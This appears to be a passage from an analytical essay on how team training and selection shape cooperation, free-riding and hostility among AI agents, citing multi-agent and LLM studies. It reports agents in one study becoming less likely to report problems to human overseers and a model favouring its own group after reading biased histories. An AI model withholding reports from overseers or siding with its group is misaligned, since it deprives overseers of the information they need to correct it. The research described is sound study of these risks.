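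Researchers have long trained agents to win as teams. *MAgent* (2017) simulated a battle between two armies of hundreds of learning agents, each army trying to eliminate the other. In another of its simulations, agents gathering food learned to try to kill one another when they came close. Killing let them monopolize the food, so spite isn't needed to explain the behavior.

Win-or-lose team games can also train language models. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), such training raised a small model's win rate from 57 to about 68 percent within 60 steps. Winning more often does not make an agent hostile. To detect hostility, researchers would have to check whether the agent still gave something up to harm outsiders when the harm no longer helped it win.

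Avalon-M1 is the clearest case of training on a group's success, though the group had no rival. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work as an organization of up to nine agents, all using the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Every agent received credit for the collective result, regardless of its own contribution. During training, the agents offered one another more help. They almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. The drop in reporting could reflect loyalty to the organization, but Zarov and colleagues suggest, more simply, that nothing in the training rewarded reporting. Their experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

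### Selecting whole teams

Developers can also keep and copy the agents that do best, which acts like natural selection. If they copy the highest-scoring individuals, agents that free-ride on their teammates spread. If they copy whole teams, free-riding gives an agent no advantage over its teammates, and teams that contain a free-rider lose more often.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) built an early system of this kind in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents learned from rewards, while simulated natural selection shaped the motivations that guided their learning, much as in the indirect evolutionary approach. Selection could act on more than one level, and it produced agents with a built-in tendency to cooperate. The tasks set each agent's interests against those of its group, so the results concern altruism and not hostility to outsiders.

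Selecting individuals within a small group can instead reduce effort. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents play a game in which they contribute to a common fund to avert a loss. Selection within a single group favored the model that contributed least, because it did better than the others in its group. When the risk of loss was 90 percent, groups chosen this way reached their target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of randomly chosen models. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favored a different model at moderate and high risk. This is Schaffer's small-population effect among language models. It reduces effort here because contributing helps everyone, whereas it raises effort in Konrad and Morath's contest because fighting hurts more people than it helps.

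Users could also produce selection by copying one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be selfish or public-spirited, then tended to copy users with higher payoffs. When the games involved larger groups, the population settled on mostly selfish agents and low total payoffs. The games included no competition between groups to offset the advantage of selfishness within a group.

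### Copies on both sides

Two rival teams of AI agents can run on the same model, as in Tonini and Galke's tournaments. Each agent's opponents are then equivalent to its identical twins. Animals would have no genetic reason to fight their identical twins, but training and instructions can still set copies of a model against each other. In the win-or-lose team games, a model that controlled both teams during training improved about as fast as one that trained against a different model.

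Copies also tend to make the same choices. If an agent in the running example knew that its two teammates would match its effort, it would choose 15, the best level for its team. If it knew that all five other agents would match its effort, it would choose zero, because the teams' chances would be even at any level. But agents may not reason this way, and different instructions for the two teams could lead copies to act differently.

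Similarity between agents can also hurt a group's performance. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model chose between two options, and some groups did better when their members did not all make the same choice. Giving each copy a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.0 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 for another, but made no difference for a third.

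Designers can examine an agent's preferences more directly than anyone can examine an animal's. Willis and colleagues had language models write their strategies as computer code, which a developer can read, test and reject before using it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) identified internal features associated with giving in Llama-3.1-8B and altered them to test whether they affect how much it gives. If rival teams could inspect each other's agents in these ways, an agent's loyalty or spite could change how much effort its opponents made, as in the models with visible preferences.

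Inspecting an agent before deployment may not reveal how it will act after it sees what others do. In Chen's experiments, GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 decisions when the history consisted of the agents' own earlier choices. It strongly favored its own group only after reading a history in which both groups favored themselves.
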